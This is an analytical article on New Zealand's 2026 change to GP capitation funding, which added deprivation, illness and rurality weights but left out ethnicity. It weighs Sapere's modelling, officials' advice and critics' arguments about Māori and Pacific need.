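The Ministry of Health's *Primary care health priorities* (2025) cites a national survey in which 15.5% of adults had skipped a visit to a doctor in the past year because of the cost. The figure was 19.6% for Māori and 22.3% for Pacific adults. If Māori and Pacific adults had made those visits, their measured use and their weight would have been higher, so the extra 6% probably understates their need. Clinicians and other advisers to the review stressed that the weights describe the care clinics provided in 2023 and take no account of unmet need.

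An ethnicity weight wouldn't have helped all Māori and Pacific patients. Sapere reports that the effect of ethnicity was positive at some ages and negative at others, so the formula could have paid less for some Māori and Pacific children than for European and Asian children. That would be hard to defend on grounds of need.

When Sapere compared patients within the same practice, the gap between the two ethnic groups shrank from 0.06 to 0.02. This may be because Māori and Pacific patients tend to use clinics that spend more time on everyone. But within each practice, Sapere had evenly spread the work done without patients present, so the comparison couldn't detect whether Māori and Pacific patients needed more of that work. Sapere also warns that controlling for differences between clinics can build past underuse into the formula.

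### How much money was at stake?

The published version of Sapere's report omits its estimates of how much individual practices would gain or lose, but the average weights allow a rough calculation. About 23% of the patients in the sample were in the Māori, Pacific and other group. Suppose a practice where this group makes up 80% of patients would receive $1 million under a formula that ignores ethnicity.

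| | Main model | Comparison within practices |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for the two groups | 0.97 and 1.03 | 0.99 and 1.01 |
| Extra money for the practice | $35,000 | $11,000 |
| Total shift to the group nationally | $10 million | $3 million |

The true amounts could be quite different. Sapere's averages count every combination of characteristics equally, however few people have it, and they hide the variation with age. The calculation also leaves the other weights unchanged, but refitting the model without ethnicity would probably raise the weights for deprivation and illness, which would make up part of the difference. Even so, ethnicity would probably have changed most practices' funding by only a few percent, far less than the increases that high-need practices required, according to the 2022 review.

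Other funding decisions could matter more than whether the formula includes ethnicity. The government gives regional networks of clinics about $67 million a year to improve access for groups in worse health. Sapere found that if this money were also divided using the new weights, practices with many Māori and Pacific patients could lose funding overall, even with ethnicity in the formula, because money meant for a few groups would be spread across the whole population. Sapere recommended keeping this money separate.

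### Three boxes for the minister

Officials advised the government several times to include ethnicity. In the Ministry of Health's *Reweighting capitation funding in primary care* (May 2025), they told the health minister, Simeon Brown, that ethnicity affected clinic use in ways that deprivation, illness and location could not explain. They ranked ethnicity last of the six factors by impact, and warned that all the weights might be inaccurate because they reflected clinic use, not unmet need.

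One of their arguments was weak. They cited the high rate of diabetes among Pacific people to show why some ethnic groups need extra care. But the illness score already counts diabetes medicines, so a clinic would receive more for a diabetic patient of any ethnicity. A better argument for an ethnicity weight would be that the score misses some needs, such as undiagnosed diabetes.

Brown then asked about using more detailed ethnic groups. Sapere had looked at several, including Chinese, Indian, Samoan and Tongan patients, and found that their patterns of use differed. Officials advised against using them because many practices would have very few patients in each group and the estimates might not be reliable.

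The Ministry of Health's *Capitation reweighting* (June 2025) gave the minister three options: include ethnicity, exclude it, or exclude it and triple the weight on deprivation. The ministry warned that excluding ethnicity would leave practices with many patients from some ethnic groups with too little money for the demand they faced. Tripling the deprivation weight would still send less money to the practices with the highest needs than including ethnicity would. The ministry called this modeling illustrative because it didn't account for how the variables affect one another, so the modeling may have overstated the loss from simply leaving ethnicity out.

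In July, Brown proposed to his fellow ministers that the formula add illness, deprivation and rurality, keep sex, and use narrower age bands (Office of the Minister of Health, *Primary health care funding improvements*, 2025). The released version of the proposal doesn't explain why ethnicity is missing, though it names Māori and Pacific peoples among the groups that have long had difficulty getting care.

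The reason was probably political. In 2024, the government had directed public services to set priorities "on the basis of need, not race", as quoted by Tenbensel and Jonas, health policy researchers at the University of Auckland. *Is ethnicity an independent predictor of health need* (2026) explains that, under the rules that followed, an agency that wants to use ethnicity to target services needs a strong rationale and has to consider other markers of need first.

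But the directive didn't force Brown to drop ethnicity. Officials thought the proposal complied with it, because capitation pays for every eligible New Zealander and doesn't reserve a service for any ethnic group. They also pointed out that the evidence for including ethnicity was robust and that ethnicity would be a minor part of the formula.

The new formula took effect on 1 July 2026. The next day, the Otago Daily Times wrote that age and sex had been the only weights "before this month". A few days later, the General Practice Owners Association (GenPro, 2026) said some practices had lost funding under the new formula.

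### Do deprivation and illness already capture need?

Brown has publicly argued that the new factors identify need directly. In the National Party's *GPs overwhelmingly back funding deal* (2026), he said the old system no longer reflected patients' needs and the new one would better recognize "the real health needs of the people each clinic serves". Replying to critics in RNZ's *GP funding changes will worsen Māori health inequities, expert says* (2025), he said Māori and Pacific peoples "in particular, will benefit".

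Gabrielle McDonald, a public health physician at the University of Otago, told RNZ that leaving out ethnicity was "illogical" because the government had accepted the rest of the expert advice. She said that Māori have higher rates of many serious illnesses even after accounting for poverty, face more barriers to seeing a doctor, and get worse treatment when they do. She and Peter Crampton, a professor of public health, wrote that they welcomed the new factors in principle but that the formula was incomplete.

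Brown and McDonald are partly answering different questions. Brown compares the new formula with the old one, which paid nothing extra for deprivation or illness. Many practices with Māori and Pacific patients may well gain from that change. McDonald compares the new formula with the one officials proposed, which would generally have paid those practices more. The new age bands may offset some of the gain over the old formula, because they raise payments for the oldest patients and fewer Māori and Pacific people live that long.

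The officials' figures don't support the stronger claim that deprivation and illness capture all of the need. Ethnicity still predicted use after Sapere accounted for both, and use probably understates the remaining need. Life expectancy also differs by ethnicity among people in similarly deprived areas. Officials reported that in more deprived areas, Māori live 7.4 years less than people who are neither Māori nor Pacific, and Pacific people live 4.6 years less. In the least deprived areas, the gap for Māori is 2.2 years.

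These gaps are good evidence that a neighborhood's deprivation doesn't explain all of the difference in health, but weaker evidence about the formula, because they don't account for illness scores and some causes of early death are beyond a clinic's control. The illness score also misses untreated illnesses, as diagnoses in claims data do. Sapere had no score for 899,091 patients, so it used scores from similar people.

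Other critics object to a double standard. Tenbensel and Jonas point out that governments routinely use age, gender and location as stand-ins for need. Loring and colleagues' *Ethnicity is an evidence-based marker of need* (2024), a medical journal editorial that officials cited, argues that the government demands more proof for ethnicity than for any of these. The similar weights for sex and ethnicity support this complaint. The editorial also calls ethnicity a stronger marker of need than rurality or deprivation. Sapere's finding that remoteness had a much larger effect on costs than ethnicity seems to contradict this, but it reflects how much people use care rather than how much they need.

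For some Māori providers, the issue goes beyond predicting costs. Te Whare o Rehua, a Māori medical provider, voted against the funding package that included the formula. According to the Eastern Bay App's *Medical centres vote against government funding package* (2026), the provider's chief executive said the package weakened obligations under Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown, and failed to build equity into the basic formula. An obligation under the treaty would remain even if another variable predicted costs as well as ethnicity does.

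Clinics accepted the package, which added $120.6 million a year, with 86% voting for it. The vote is weak evidence of their views on ethnicity, because they had to accept or reject the whole package. GenPro's chair said in *Historic vote backs historic change for general practice funding* (2026) that the discussion about ethnicity "is not over". In October, the college that represents family doctors (RNZCGP) warned in *Workforce stability as a foundation for health equity* (2026) that leaving ethnicity out risks continuing inequities. The following month, the Green Party promised to carry out Sapere's recommendations, according to General Practitioners Aotearoa's *GPA secures big GP funding commitment from Greens, but more work needed* (2026).

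### Ethnicity in the other payments

New Zealand still uses ethnicity to fund clinics outside the main formula. *Equity Adjustments to Primary Care Capitation Funding*, a guide from the national health agency, Te Whatu Ora, describes a separate payment of $24.4 million a year that went to 100 Māori and Pacific partner practices and to 73 others where more than half of the patients were Māori or Pacific. Another scheme pays practices to keep their fees low if at least half of their patients are Māori, Pacific or from the most deprived fifth of areas. In June 2026, GenPro complained that the reform had left both payments in place, calling them "big distortions".

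The government still directs money by ethnicity, through an equity payment more than twice the size of the about $10 million that an ethnicity weight would have moved. But the payment is less precise than a weight, which would have adjusted funding for each patient at any practice. A practice just under the halfway mark can miss out entirely, and a Māori patient at a mostly European practice brings it no extra money.

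### What could the new formula's data show?

The government plans to review the formula every five years, starting in 2028. Some of the data needed for the first review should exist by then. In the New Zealand Government's *New funding to reward GP clinics delivering results* (2026), Brown said that clinics' results would be reported by ethnicity, deprivation and rurality. Health New Zealand will also track emergency visits and avoidable hospital admissions.

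To settle the dispute, analysts would need to compare individual patients for whom the formula pays the same amount, because separate tables for ethnicity and deprivation can't show whether one explains the other. If Māori patients have more avoidable hospital admissions than others with the same age, sex, illness score and type of neighborhood, the formula probably underestimates their need. If there is no difference, Brown's case becomes much stronger.

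Analysts could also check whether a practice's Māori and Pacific patients visit more often after its funding rises. If they do, and similar patients elsewhere don't, high fees or a lack of appointments had probably been keeping them away. This will be difficult to test by 2028 because, according to GenPro, many practices that lost out are receiving transitional payments over four years.

Simply refitting Sapere's model to newer records could mislead the reviewers. If practices with many Māori and Pacific patients receive too little money, they may offer fewer appointments, and their patients will visit less often. The effect of ethnicity would then look smaller, which would make the decision to leave it out seem right.
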